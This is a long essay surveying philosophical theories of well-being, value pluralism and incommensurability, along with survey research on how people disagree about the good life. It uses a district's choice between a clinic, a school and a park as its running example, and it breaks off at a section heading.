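# Who decides what counts as an improved human condition: disagreement about the good and the aggregation of values

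## What is being decided when a life is said to have improved?

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Governments, charities and international bodies try to raise it among people who disagree about what it is. In the fourth century BCE, Plato wrote a dialogue in which Socrates and Protagoras discuss whether it comes down to pleasure, and philosophers still haven't settled the question. Anyone who tries to improve other people's lives still has to act on some standard of improvement, and some of those people will reject it. Philosophers of well-being ask what is good for a person. Social choice theorists, many of them economists, study how to combine many people's rankings or gains into one collective ranking. Political philosophers ask who may enforce a decision on people who think it wrong.

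Suppose that a district can pay for a clinic, a school or a park, but only one of them, and that residents disagree about which would improve life there most. Whoever chooses has to settle four things, knowingly or not:

- what well-being consists in: whether learning, say, is good for a child in itself or only because it leads to a more enjoyable life;
- how to weight the parts of well-being, if it has several, so that a gain in health can stand against a loss of learning;
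- how to combine the gains of different people (aggregation), since the clinic might do a great deal for forty patients and the park a little for four thousand walkers;
- who has the authority to settle the other three: the council, the residents, a panel of doctors or a national ministry.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A resident may be certain that study makes for the best life and still deny that the council should steer people towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes the general point that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that someone could hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people while strictly opposing interference in their lives.

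Well-being is also narrower than "improvement" in everyday speech. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, separates it from material welfare (health, safety, schooling and other conditions of life), from how a life feels from the inside, and from how admirable a life is. Someone who gives up a prized ambition to help their family may have more joy and less stress, and may have chosen rightly, yet still have a life that is worse for them. A district budget mostly pays for material welfare, and Scanlon thinks it is right for public standards to be limited in this way. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, and the economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing what people are able to do and be. Both lists cover only what social institutions have a responsibility to provide, and two lives that score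 the same on them can differ greatly in how good they are for the people living them. So the council may have good reason to use a narrower standard than any resident would use for their own life.

### Four theories of well-being

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, classified theories of well-being as hedonist, desire-fulfilment or objective-list, and most philosophers have kept these categories. Some add a fourth, based on life satisfaction.

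Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, measured each pleasure and pain by its intensity and duration. Hedonism is obviously appealing, because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who got no enjoyment from it. It also makes different benefits easier to compare. Heathwood (2010) points out in *Welfare* that a hedonist can compare a piece of knowledge with a bit of extra freedom by asking how each affects the person's pleasure and pain.

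The best-known objection to the view that only experience matters comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would believe it was real. Nozick expected readers to refuse a lifetime in the tank because people want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not only to have the feeling of it. If he is right, something besides experience matters to them.

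Many philosophers treated this as a refutation of hedonism, but surveys have since made it look weaker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in a study by Weijers refused to plug in, as did 71% in a study by Hindriks and Douven. But when De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, only 13% chose reality. People who cared mainly about contact with reality should have answered both questions similarly, so much of the original refusal looks like a preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers also asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half of their time in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. De Brigard's samples were small, and both he and Weijers surveyed students. The results are reason not to dismiss hedonism on a first reaction alone, but they aren't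 an argument for it, since a bias towards staying put could hide a preference either way.

Desire theorists begin with people who care about something other than pleasure. Heathwood describes a woman who wants to climb the world's tallest peaks and will forgo pleasure to do it. How well her life goes seems to depend on whether she climbs them. On this view, well-being consists in actually getting what one wants, whether or not a feeling of satisfaction follows. Economists found the idea attractive because choices are easier to observe than feelings. The view also explains why life in the experience machine would be worse for most people, since someone who wants to write a novel would only seem to write one there.

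The problem is that people sometimes want things by mistake. In Heathwood's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is water, but it is sulphuric acid. The usual response is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. But a fully informed version of the man might love caviar and experimental music, and giving them to the actual man, who hates them, would not benefit him. Being fully informed also doesn't rule out strange desires. Parfit takes from Rawls the example of a man who knows he could make important advances in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then best for him, while those who cannot accept this are appealing to a standard outside his desires.

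Objective-list theorists state that standard openly, holding that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, with deception and loss of liberty among the bad things. The strongest support for such lists is that people usually want a friendship because they think it is good, rather than the reverse. Against this, Heathwood imagines a carpenter who finds intellectual work completely hollow and is happy with his trade and his softball. It is hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake, without any interest in it, would make his life better for him. Parfit mentions a possible compromise, on which people benefit from the combination of having knowledge, love or beauty and strongly wanting it. This would explain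 why studying chemistry does not benefit the carpenter, but it would also give up the claim that the goods on the list benefit people whatever their attitude to them.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* faults Parfit's division of theories for omitting the philosopher L. W. Sumner's view that well-being is satisfaction with one's own life, so long as the satisfaction does not rest on fundamental error. The theory is attractive because it lets people judge their own lives by their own standards. Survey researchers collect similar judgments when they ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) objects that such judgments can change too easily. If someone decides on Monday that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which they have done, and on Tuesday that all that matters is being King of England, their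 well-being would fall from the maximum to the minimum overnight with no other change in their life. Sumner's requirement that the judgment be informed does not prevent this, because the person has made no factual error on either day. The same paper doubts that the life-satisfaction theory is a separate theory, and classes it with the desire theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole.

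These theories can imply different judgments of the same life. Nozick describes a person who takes pride in their art, marriage and children, and never learns that the critics only pretend to admire the work, the spouse has affairs and the children detest their parent. A hedonist has to say that this life goes as well as one with the same feelings and no deception. A desire theorist will usually say that it goes badly, because the person wanted the admiration and love to be real. An objective-list theorist who counts deception as an evil agrees, and would do so even if the person did not care whether they were deceived. On a simple life-satisfaction view, the life goes well because the person approves of it, but on Sumner's version it does not if the person would stop approving of it after learning the truth.

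Parfit also uses the real case of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. By Bentham's calculation of pleasure and pain, Freud chose the worse state. On a desire theory, the choice was good simply because Freud wanted it. A list theorist has to weigh clear thought against great pain before judging the choice, and a life-satisfaction theorist has to know what Freud thought of his life overall. If the district built its clinic and judged it by the amount of pain relieved, a patient like Freud would be recorded as a failure.

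The list theorist's difficulty over Freud is how to weigh different goods, and people who settle on a single good still face a problem of weights. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist like Bentham, thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, so that no amount of a low pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Bentham's method implies that the faint pleasures of an oyster, if it lived long enough, would add up to more than eighty good years of human life. Desire theorists divide in a similar way. Parfit imagines an injection that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful craving every morning for another dose, which is free and always available. Anyone who adds up satisfied desires by strength must call the addiction a benefit. Parfit found that implausible and preferred to count only what people want for their life as a whole. Weighting is harder still for value pluralists,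 who hold that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one, and Heathwood reports that some philosophers doubt whether there is any fact about the right weights.

### Facts, values and interests

Residents who argue about the clinic and the school may not be disagreeing about well-being. Stevenson's *Facts and Values* (1963) distinguishes disagreement in belief, where two people hold opinions that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they favour things that cannot both happen. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in belief, while friends who want to dine at different restaurants disagree in attitude. In one of Stevenson's examples, which is close to the district's choice, a progressive mayor wants modern school buildings and large parks, and the older citizens oppose them.

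Most public arguments mix the two. How many patients the clinic would treat and whether people would use the park are questions of fact, which evidence can in principle settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes two researchers who agree about which treatment may cure which of two diseases. They have money to develop only one treatment, and they disagree about which disease to tackle. More data on the treatments would not help, because they already agree about those facts. Stevenson identifies which sort of disagreement dominates by looking at what ends the argument. In a wage dispute, a union will stop arguing about the cost of living once the company agrees to pay more, even if the company still disputes the figures.

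Stevenson thought that ethical language works largely by expressing attitudes, but the distinction does not depend on that theory. An objective-list theorist can say that residents who disagree about the worth of learning disagree about something that is true or false, even though no survey of the district could settle it.

However, "attitude" covers conflicts of interest as well as disagreements about value. Two parents at opposite ends of the district may agree on every fact, and on what makes a child's life go well, while each wants the school at their own end. Neither thinks the other is mistaken about anything. Free buses or a second site might satisfy them both, but would not settle a disagreement between two residents about whether schooling is good for a child who hates it. People tend to express their interests in the language of values, as when Stevenson's union representative calls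 higher pay "only right". Once they do, they have usually raised a real evaluative question about how to divide gains between people.

### Preference, utility, the Pareto principle and legitimacy

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options from better to worse, which doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a resident ranks the clinic above the school and the school above the park, the ordering does not show whether she finds the school nearly as good as the clinic or barely better than the park. Economists generally assume that an ordering is complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences.

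Utility is a number that represents either how good an option is for a person or how strongly the person prefers it, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Economists once tied it to pleasure. Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked that practice around 1900, and by the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to keep only the order of a person's preferences. If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for clinic, school and park mean the same as 100, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought magnitudes back by looking at preferences between gambles. If the clinic is assigned 10 and the park 0, and the resident is indifferent between the school for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the clinic and a 60% chance of the park, the school gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 25, 13 and 5 would work equally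 well, because the step from school to clinic is still one and a half times the step from park to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this utility, which is built from preferences, is very different from the older, hedonic kind. A 4 for her and a 4 for her neighbour do not show that the two would gain equally, since that would take an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whether one person is better off than another or gains more.

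According to the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher. If every resident prefers the high street to the ring road for the clinic, the high street is the better site. The principle does not rank the clinic against the school if even one resident disagrees with the rest. A vote is the obvious next step, but it raises other problems. Residents can also agree because they share a mistake. They might all want a park on a piece of land without knowing that it is poisoned, much as the man in Heathwood's example wanted his glass of acid.

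Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a decision, whether or not the decision is correct. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that a regime has authority over them, while most philosophers use it to mean that the authority is actually justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) cites Rawls's view that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. The district council could likewise have the right to choose the park and be wrong about what would do residents the most good. A doctor who correctly saw that the clinic would do more for them would not gain the right to spend their taxes on it.

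## Is there one correct ranking of human goods?

A doctor who says the clinic would do residents more good than the park can be right only if there is a fact about how relief from illness compares in value with afternoons outdoors. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist and, if they do, whether they cover every choice or only the easy ones. Isaiah Berlin remarked in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture in 1958, that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means. If there were one correct ranking of ends and everyone knew it, the district could leave the choice between the clinic and the park to technical experts.

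### One value or several

Monists such as Bentham hold that only one value is ultimate, and that other things are good because they contribute to it. Pluralists hold that several values are basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from the weaker claim, which almost everyone accepts, that many different kinds of thing are good. G. E. Moore accepted the weaker claim but was still a monist, because he thought that all good things share a single property, goodness, and that people compare them by how much of it they have. Judith Jarvis Thomson found this preposterous. She thought a book can be good to read, good for teaching philosophy or good for children, but could make no sense of the idea that it might also be just plain good.

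Berlin's pluralism holds that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine values, that a society often has to give up some of one to get more of another, and that the loss is real even when the choice is right. Berlin rejected the belief that all good things must fit together in some perfect arrangement. He blamed that belief for a great deal of political cruelty, since people who expect a final harmony can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. His account contains many ambiguities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and later philosophers have tried to work out what it commits them to.

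Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker used the experience of regret to argue for pluralism. If only one value were at stake, someone who chose correctly would get more of it and have nothing to regret. Yet a resident who rightly backs the clinic may still be sorry about the school, because better health doesn't replace what the children would have learned. Such regret is decent evidence that health and learning are different goods, but it doesn't show that nobody can rank them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person who clearly prefers vanilla can choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate.

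Monists reply that people trade goods against each other all the time, and could not do so sensibly without some common measure of what they gain and lose. Workers give up pay for free time, and councils cut school budgets to fund clinics. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the pluralist an answer. She agrees that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, but the respect can be just a list. "Goodness as a career" might mean only salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family, with no further quantity that these produce. Residents need no unit of goodness to see that an excellent school is better for their district than a filthy clinic. So trade-offs show that people can often rank different goods, which is less than the monist needs. The pluralist still has to explain how the items on the list weigh against each other, and the monist has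 to show that the one value really is one. If "well-being" is just a name for a group of things such as pleasure, health and achievement, then a theory on which only well-being matters is not really monist.

*Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, 1994) distinguishes the claim that values are plural from the claim that people cannot assess goods along a single metric. The second claim is called incommensurability. Goods may still have a ranking without a common metric, since oatmeal can be a better breakfast than cereal even if nobody can say by how much. A more troubling possibility is that some options have no ranking at all.

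Pluralism is also different from relativism. A relativist thinks that value depends on the society or person doing the valuing. A pluralist can think that health, learning and friendship are good for people everywhere and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) says that pluralists accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value and relativists do not. If the council spent the money on a gold statue of the mayor, a pluralist could say that this was a worse choice than the clinic, the school or the park. The political philosopher John Gray read Berlin as ruling out judgements of progress or decline across different traditions. Parfit (1991) objected that this was not Berlin's view: great figures from different traditions can stand at the same high level, and each can still be better than lesser figures from either.

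### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this argument famous in the 1980s with the example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that, after careful thought, the following all seem true:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original law career.
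3. The law career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the music career.

The two careers are not equally good, although the first statement alone might suggest that they are. If they were equal, anything better than the law career would also be better than the music career, but the better-paid law career is better than the original one and not better than music. The same reasoning applies to the district. If the clinic and the school were exactly equal, adding one chair to the clinic's waiting room would make the clinic the right choice, which is hard to believe.

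One objection is that one career may be better than another, or exactly as good, but the comparison is too difficult for anyone to tell. Chang first replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A drinker finds that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. The drinker has nothing left to find out, because they can tell by tasting which drink tastes better to them. This reply works only for matters of taste, and a sceptic can accept it while insisting that careers and public policies are different. So Chang adds the example of a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length and concluded that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the members aren't in doubt, because they have positive evidence that neither is better.

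She also has a more abstract version, which does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Law is better than music if the lawyer's salary is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. She assumes that, with careers so different, one extra dollar can't change law from worse than music to better. There must then be some salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would change law from worse to better. The assumption rules that out, so the two are not equal at that salary either.

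Someone who believes that law overtakes music at an exact salary, though one too fine for anyone to detect, will reject the assumption about the dollar. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, defend a general view that supports this position. They argue that for every comparative expression in ordinary language, if it applies to two things, one is at least as tall, or as heavy, or as good as the other. Some of their arguments use the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that the better-paid law career just counts as good, the original one just fails to, and music can't be ranked against either. If music is good, the principle makes it better than the original law career. If music isn't good, the better-paid law career is better than music. Either way, music can be ranked against one of the law careers, which contradicts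 the supposition. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to these arguments and defend the possibility of incomparability. The principle is open to doubt, since it is not obvious that a career that barely counts as good on one set of merits must be better than one that barely fails to on quite different merits.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

If the small-improvement argument works, something unusual is true of law and music, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

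Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in his terms, meaning that no ranking holds between them, however much anyone knows about them. He thought that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. For example, most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people who are willing to compare companionship with money are not capable of that kind of companionship, though their lives may be fulfilling in other ways. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who put money first was acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz also held that there are good reasons for either career and that a person may choose either. That is plausible if a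 choice is justified whenever no alternative is better. But some theorists require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, and by that standard nobody could justify choosing law or music.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being on a par. She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal in creativity either. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor, Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. A small change in one respect surely can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is comparable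 with the sculptor one step up from Talentlessi, and with the next, and so on up to Michelangelo.

Chang admits an exception that matters for public decisions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one outcome is better than another only if someone gains and no one loses. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. If the 9 in the second outcome rises to 10, that outcome becomes better than the first. A small change here makes incomparable outcomes comparable, because the rule does not let one person's gain offset the other's loss.

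Chang's argument also resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the reasoning about Mozart goes wrong in the same way, because "is comparable with" is also vague.

The philosopher John Broome thinks that vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. Just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that law is the better career. His early case relied on what he called the collapsing principle. On this principle, if it is definitely false that music is better than law, but not definitely false that law is better than music, then law is definitely better. Elson's counterexample is a traveller who wants to visit a large country and has no other preference about size. Ireland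 is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but France would then have to be definitely large, which it isn't. Broome concedes the point in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), and relies there mainly on an argument about choices over time.

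Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France must either stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. In Broome's version, he turns down a fairly safe passage and stays. The next day only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. He ends up with something definitely worse than the safer passage he could have had. If staying is incomparable with both passages, neither choice was wrong. If the comparison is merely vague, at least one was. Any way of making "better" precise ranks all three options, with the safe passage above the dangerous one. Staying must then rank below the safe passage or above the dangerous one, so the student chose the worse option at least once, although there may be no fact about which time.

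Chang draws the opposite lesson from such cases. People change direction in life, often giving something up, and she thinks this need not be a mistake. Her view is more convincing for a banker who leaves for interior design and returns years later without the old bonus than for a student who reverses himself overnight. She also points out that one can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation or by tossing a coin, and nothing remains to argue about. Tossing a coin would not settle whether it is morally better to keep a promise or to bring about great happiness. This seems to be the strongest objection to Broome's view, although a defender could say that value words are vague in a special way that leaves room for argument. Elson's *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017) defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, so the loss of that principle did not end the debate.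 Raz, Chang and Broome may also each be right about some cases. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) gives a formal model in which value comparisons can be vague and some options are also incommensurable.

For the district, these views differ less in practice than in philosophy. On any of them, a good clinic is better than a bad one and almost anything is better than the statue, but the clinic does not definitely rank above the school when the two are close rivals. The ranking therefore has gaps, which may be large. Grant (2014), in a thesis on judicial reasoning, argues that even a big improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice.

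### Does disagreement show that there is no correct ranking?

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that there were no objective values, and one of his arguments in *Ethics* (1977) started from disagreement. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, periods and groups within a society. Mackie thought this was more likely to be because people's moral beliefs reflect the ways of life they grew up in than because there are moral facts that most people perceive badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse.

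Mackie did not claim that disagreement alone shows there are no moral facts. Scientists disagree about the origin of the universe, and nobody infers that there are no facts about it. But he thought scientific disputes usually arise because people are speculating from inadequate evidence, and he doubted that the same was true of moral disputes.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are objectively true, have several replies. They argue that much moral disagreement comes from inadequate evidence, self-interest, or religious and factual beliefs that people could revise. They also argue that people may share basic principles but apply them in different conditions. A desert village and a rainy one can have opposite rules about water even though both care about survival and fairness. Mackie anticipated this reply and answered that people often judge things right or wrong from an immediate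 response, without relying on a general principle. Realists also point out that philosophers persistently disagree about whether there are objective values. If persistent disagreement were enough to show that a question has no true answer, it would count against Mackie's own thesis that there are none.

The small-improvement argument suggests a further reply for anyone who accepts gaps in the ranking. If the clinic and the school are on a par, a resident who prefers the clinic and a neighbour who prefers the school may both be reasonable, and it would be surprising if everyone agreed. Strictly, each would still be mistaken to insist that their favourite was better. However, this only explains disagreement about how to rank things that are good. It does not explain disputes over whether something, such as chastity or martial honour, has any value at all.

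Together, these replies weaken Mackie's argument but do not defeat it. A realist who believes in a complete and correct ranking has to explain why so many intelligent people have failed to find it, while one who believes in a ranking with gaps has less to explain. The strength of the argument against either realist depends on how much disagreement would remain among well-informed people who had nothing to gain.

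### From pluralism to liberal politics

Berlin thought that his pluralism supported liberalism. In his view, people have to choose between values because values collide and no formula settles every conflict, and this is why they value the freedom to choose so highly. But his argument leaves open who should choose, since a ruler who picks one set of values for the whole country has also made an unavoidable choice.

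Two political theorists have tried to show that pluralism supports liberalism. George Crowder at first denied that it does, but in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he argued that people who take many values seriously have reason to want a society in which many of those values can flourish. He added that choosing well among conflicting values, without a formula, takes independent judgement, which liberal states protect and encourage. William Galston, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), was warier of making independent judgement an ideal for everyone, since some worthwhile lives depend on tradition or obedience. He argued that if many ways of life are legitimate and no single ranking of them is correct, a state has no good reason to force one on people who live by another. He concluded that there should be a presumption in favour of letting individuals and groups live by their own sense of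 what matters.

Gray accepted pluralism but denied that liberalism follows from it. Liberty and independent judgement are only some of the values that collide. If they don't rank above order, piety or solidarity in every society, a society that gives up some liberty for solidarity isn't necessarily making a mistake. Crowder's appeal to diversity faces the same problem, because a world of many different societies, some of them illiberal, could also be diverse. Robert Talisse objected that pluralism is a thesis about what values are like, so nothing about what governments ought to do follows from it without a further premise.

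Galston needs that premise to get from "no single ranking is correct" to "the state may not enforce one". It would be something like the principle that a state may coerce people in the name of a ranking only if it can show them that the ranking is better than theirs. Many people find this principle attractive, but it concerns the justification of power, and a monist could accept it as easily as a pluralist. Without it, the absence of a correct ranking could equally mean that the government's ranking is as acceptable as anyone else's. Galston has therefore shown that pluralism can strengthen a case for liberalism that already includes a liberal premise. In *Law-Making and Incommensurability*, the jurist Mather (2002) sets out arguments from incommensurability both for and against liberalism. Raz was a pluralist and a liberal who thought that governments should promote good ways of life. Liberals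 also don't have to be pluralists, since one can defend toleration on other grounds. Rawls based his defence on reasonable disagreement, which can exist whether or not some ranking is correct.

Knowing the correct ranking, if there is one, would not give the doctor the right to overrule the other residents. If there is no correct ranking of the clinic and the school, the question of who may decide remains, because the district has money for only one building. Grant argues that the authority of law can sometimes give people a conclusive reason to choose one of two incommensurable options. If the council votes for the school, its officials may then be bound to build it, although the clinic would have been no worse. This holds only if the council had the authority to decide, and no ranking of health and learning could give it that authority.

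## How far do people disagree about the good life, and do facts and discussion bring them together?

Mackie's argument depends on how much people really disagree. Surveys show how much people now differ in their conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worth living. It is harder to find out whether better information would bring them together, because nobody is fully informed. Philosophers have argued about what a fully informed person would want, and political scientists have given ordinary people some facts and had them talk for a weekend.

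People can agree on which goods matter without agreeing on how much each one matters. Two parents may both want health, learning and friends for their children, but only one would accept a much worse school for a slightly better clinic. Researchers can find out which goods people value by asking them, but they have to make people choose between goods to learn how much they value each one.

### Agreement on a list

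When the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies in 2021 what made their lives meaningful, family was the most common answer in 14 of them. Health came first in Spain, material well-being in South Korea, and society and its institutions in Taiwan. The median share who mentioned family was only 38%, probably because people answered in their own words and mentioned whatever came to mind first. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi found a similar pattern in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), which used ratings of values as guiding principles in life. On average, teachers from 56 nations and students from 54 rated care for people close to them, independence and concern for everyone's welfare near the top, and power and tradition near the bottom.

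The World Values Survey has polled people in about a hundred countries since 1981. Large majorities almost everywhere call family very important in their lives, but the share who say the same of religion ranges from under a tenth in China and Japan to nearly all in Indonesia. A believer who thinks closeness to God is the chief good may agree with an atheist about family and health and still think the atheist is missing what matters most.

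Lists of what makes a good life also look more widely shared when nobody has to leave anything off. Burns, Sargent and Crisp (2025), in *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, showed 1,044 people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and Malaysia 21 statements and asked them to pick the five that best reflected flourishing in life. No statement was chosen by a majority. The most popular, such as feeling calm and peaceful or having people around who really care, were each chosen by between 35% and 38%. These low percentages are weak evidence of deep disagreement, because random picks would have given each statement only about 24%, and a person who left out good sleep need not think it worthless. The countries differed little. One of the wider gaps was over feeling calm and peaceful, which 31% of British and 47% of Malaysian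 respondents chose. All the respondents were English speakers who had joined a paid online panel, so they may have been more alike than the general populations of their countries.

VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) started from common ground of this kind in *The Global Flourishing Study*. They surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and combined the answers to twelve questions into an index, a single weighted score for several dimensions of a life. The questions covered happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, and each had equal weight. They left spiritual well-being out of the index because the world's religions understand it so differently.

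People reported how well they are doing on that list, not whether they accept it. The averages of 8.10 in Indonesia and 5.89 in Japan are therefore not evidence that Indonesians and Japanese want different things. VanderWeele and colleagues also warn against treating the averages as a ranking, because people in different cultures may read the questions and use the scale differently. The order of countries also depends on what is on the list. Without the two questions about money worries, India rises from 19th to 12th and Sweden drops from 13th to 18th.

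### Disagreement about weights

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 4,608 American internet users to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in a few aspects of well-being over the next four years. One option might bring somewhat better health, for example, and the other a much stronger sense of purpose. The aspects came from a list of 136 that the researchers had compiled from philosophy, psychology and economics. From the choices, they estimated how much weight the average respondent gave each aspect.

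When the choices concerned respondents' own lives, the top ten aspects included their own and their family's well-being, health, financial security, being a good and moral person, and having a meaningful life. Life satisfaction came eleventh. Power over others, social status and fame after death came near the bottom, with weights near or below zero. People's behaviour suggests they care a good deal more about status than that, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have.

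Different groups put similar weights on aspects of their own lives, with correlations between groups ranging from 0.86 (liberals and moderates) to 0.91 (men and women). They agreed less when they voted on imaginary national policies that would change such aspects for everyone. In those votes, the correlation between liberals and conservatives was only 0.60. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first and conservatives ranked it 113th, while conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th and liberals ranked it 111th. Each person cast only five of these votes, so the estimates are noisy and the true correlation is probably higher. But relative to the average aspect, conservatives gave nature only about a quarter of the weight that liberals did, and noise is unlikely to account for a gap that large. People can therefore want similar things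 for themselves but different things from government, so a council that asked residents only about their own lives would miss much of their disagreement.

Group averages also hide how much individuals differ. In a follow-up study, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had 896 Americans rate their current level of 126 aspects from 0 to 100 and then make choices between small changes, 574,282 in all. One choice might be between four more points for the happiness of their family and five more for having their cultures and traditions honoured. The researchers conclude that people value family, money and health most. To parents, one more point of their children's health was worth as much as 67 points of an average aspect.

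As in the earlier study, men and women gave similar weights on average, and so did richer and poorer respondents, but individuals within each group differed widely. Even for happiness and life satisfaction, which were among the aspects respondents valued most consistently, someone one standard deviation above the typical respondent gave about two to two and a half times the typical weight. So if the council knew a resident's age, sex and income, it would still know little about which trade-offs that resident would accept.

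Some of this variation reflects people's circumstances rather than different values. For many aspects, people who had less put more weight on getting more. A resident in poor health may want the clinic more than a healthy neighbour does, even if they share exactly the same conception of the good. Older respondents cared more about physical health, and unemployed ones about freedom from anxiety. For other aspects the pattern was flat or reversed, which Benjamin and colleagues interpret as real differences in taste. Political differences look more like differences of value, since Democrats gave more weight to women being treated fairly and Republicans to having their culture and traditions honoured.

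The 896 respondents are an unusual group because, of the 5,970 people who completed the first survey, they are the ones who passed strict quality checks and kept answering through nine more rounds. All of them were paid online workers. They may also have answered to look good, although the researchers' measure of social desirability explained only about 15% of the variation in weights between aspects. The choices were between imaginary lives, and people may choose differently when the loss is real.

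Smaller experiments on health also suggest that people in the same country can differ widely even when national averages are similar. In *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a study of care for people with several chronic diseases, respondents on average gave the most weight to enjoyment of life and the least to the cost of care, but individuals varied widely around every average. *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* reports largely similar preferences in the United Kingdom and Australia.

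Philosophers also disagree about well-being. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who publish in English, about 970 answered a question on theories of well-being. 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism, while 20% gave some other answer (a few chose more than one). They agreed more about Nozick's experience machine, which 77% would refuse to enter and 13% would enter. About 70% of respondents also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Many philosophers therefore accept something close to reasonable disagreement, which is disagreement that persists among people who reason competently and in good faith. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, most of them work in the United States, and the question on well-being was optional for many.

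### Would fully informed people agree?

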